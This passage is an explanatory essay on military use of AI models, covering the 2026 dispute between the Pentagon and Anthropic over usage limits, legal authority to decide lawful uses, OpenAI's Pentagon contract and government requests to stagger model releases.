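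A company that hosts its own model can also withdraw it faster than an army can recall equipment. OpenAI says it can stop the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an order, whereas an army that finds a fault in a rifle sight has to reach every soldier who carries one. Approval can therefore be more provisional for a hosted model than for equipment in the field. This advantage is smaller if a military runs the model on its own classified network.

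### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed whether a supplier could limit military use of its model. Anthropic's terms for Claude excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, and Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and said the company had offered to work with the department on improving them.

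On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. Anthropic sued in March. In early rulings, a federal judge in California suspended the measures, but an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

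The Pentagon had a good argument that governments, rather than companies, should decide what is lawful. Humanitarian law binds states, and the ICRC says a buyer should not rely on a manufacturer's favourable legal opinion, so it would be odd if an unfavourable one were binding. Voters can also remove a government, but they have no such control over a company that decides how their army may fight.

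Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was largely about reliability, and the Pentagon's legal authority does not make a model more reliable. A state that wants to be free to use a model for any lawful purpose still has to establish which uses are lawful. For a machine-learning system, the answer depends on facts the supplier often knows best. A reviewing lawyer who received Amodei's warning would need either test results showing that the system was reliable enough or a restriction on the weapon. Defence contracts could require the supplier to list the uses it considers unsafe and the ministry's lawyers to reply in writing before approval. The state would still make the decision, but there would be a record of whether it had ignored the warning.

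The dispute suggests that a supplier can withhold its product but can't bind the state, which can use another supplier. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. The contract language it published bars using its system to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit is weaker than Anthropic's, because Directive 3000.09 does not always require human control and the department can rewrite the directive.

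Governments can also pressure suppliers to be cautious. Stan (2026) reported in June, in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, that security concerns had led the administration to ask OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer.

The United States attacked Iran the day after Trump's order, while Claude was still in use inside Maven. Neither of Anthropic's exclusions covered target recommendation of that kind, because a person was supposed to approve each strike.
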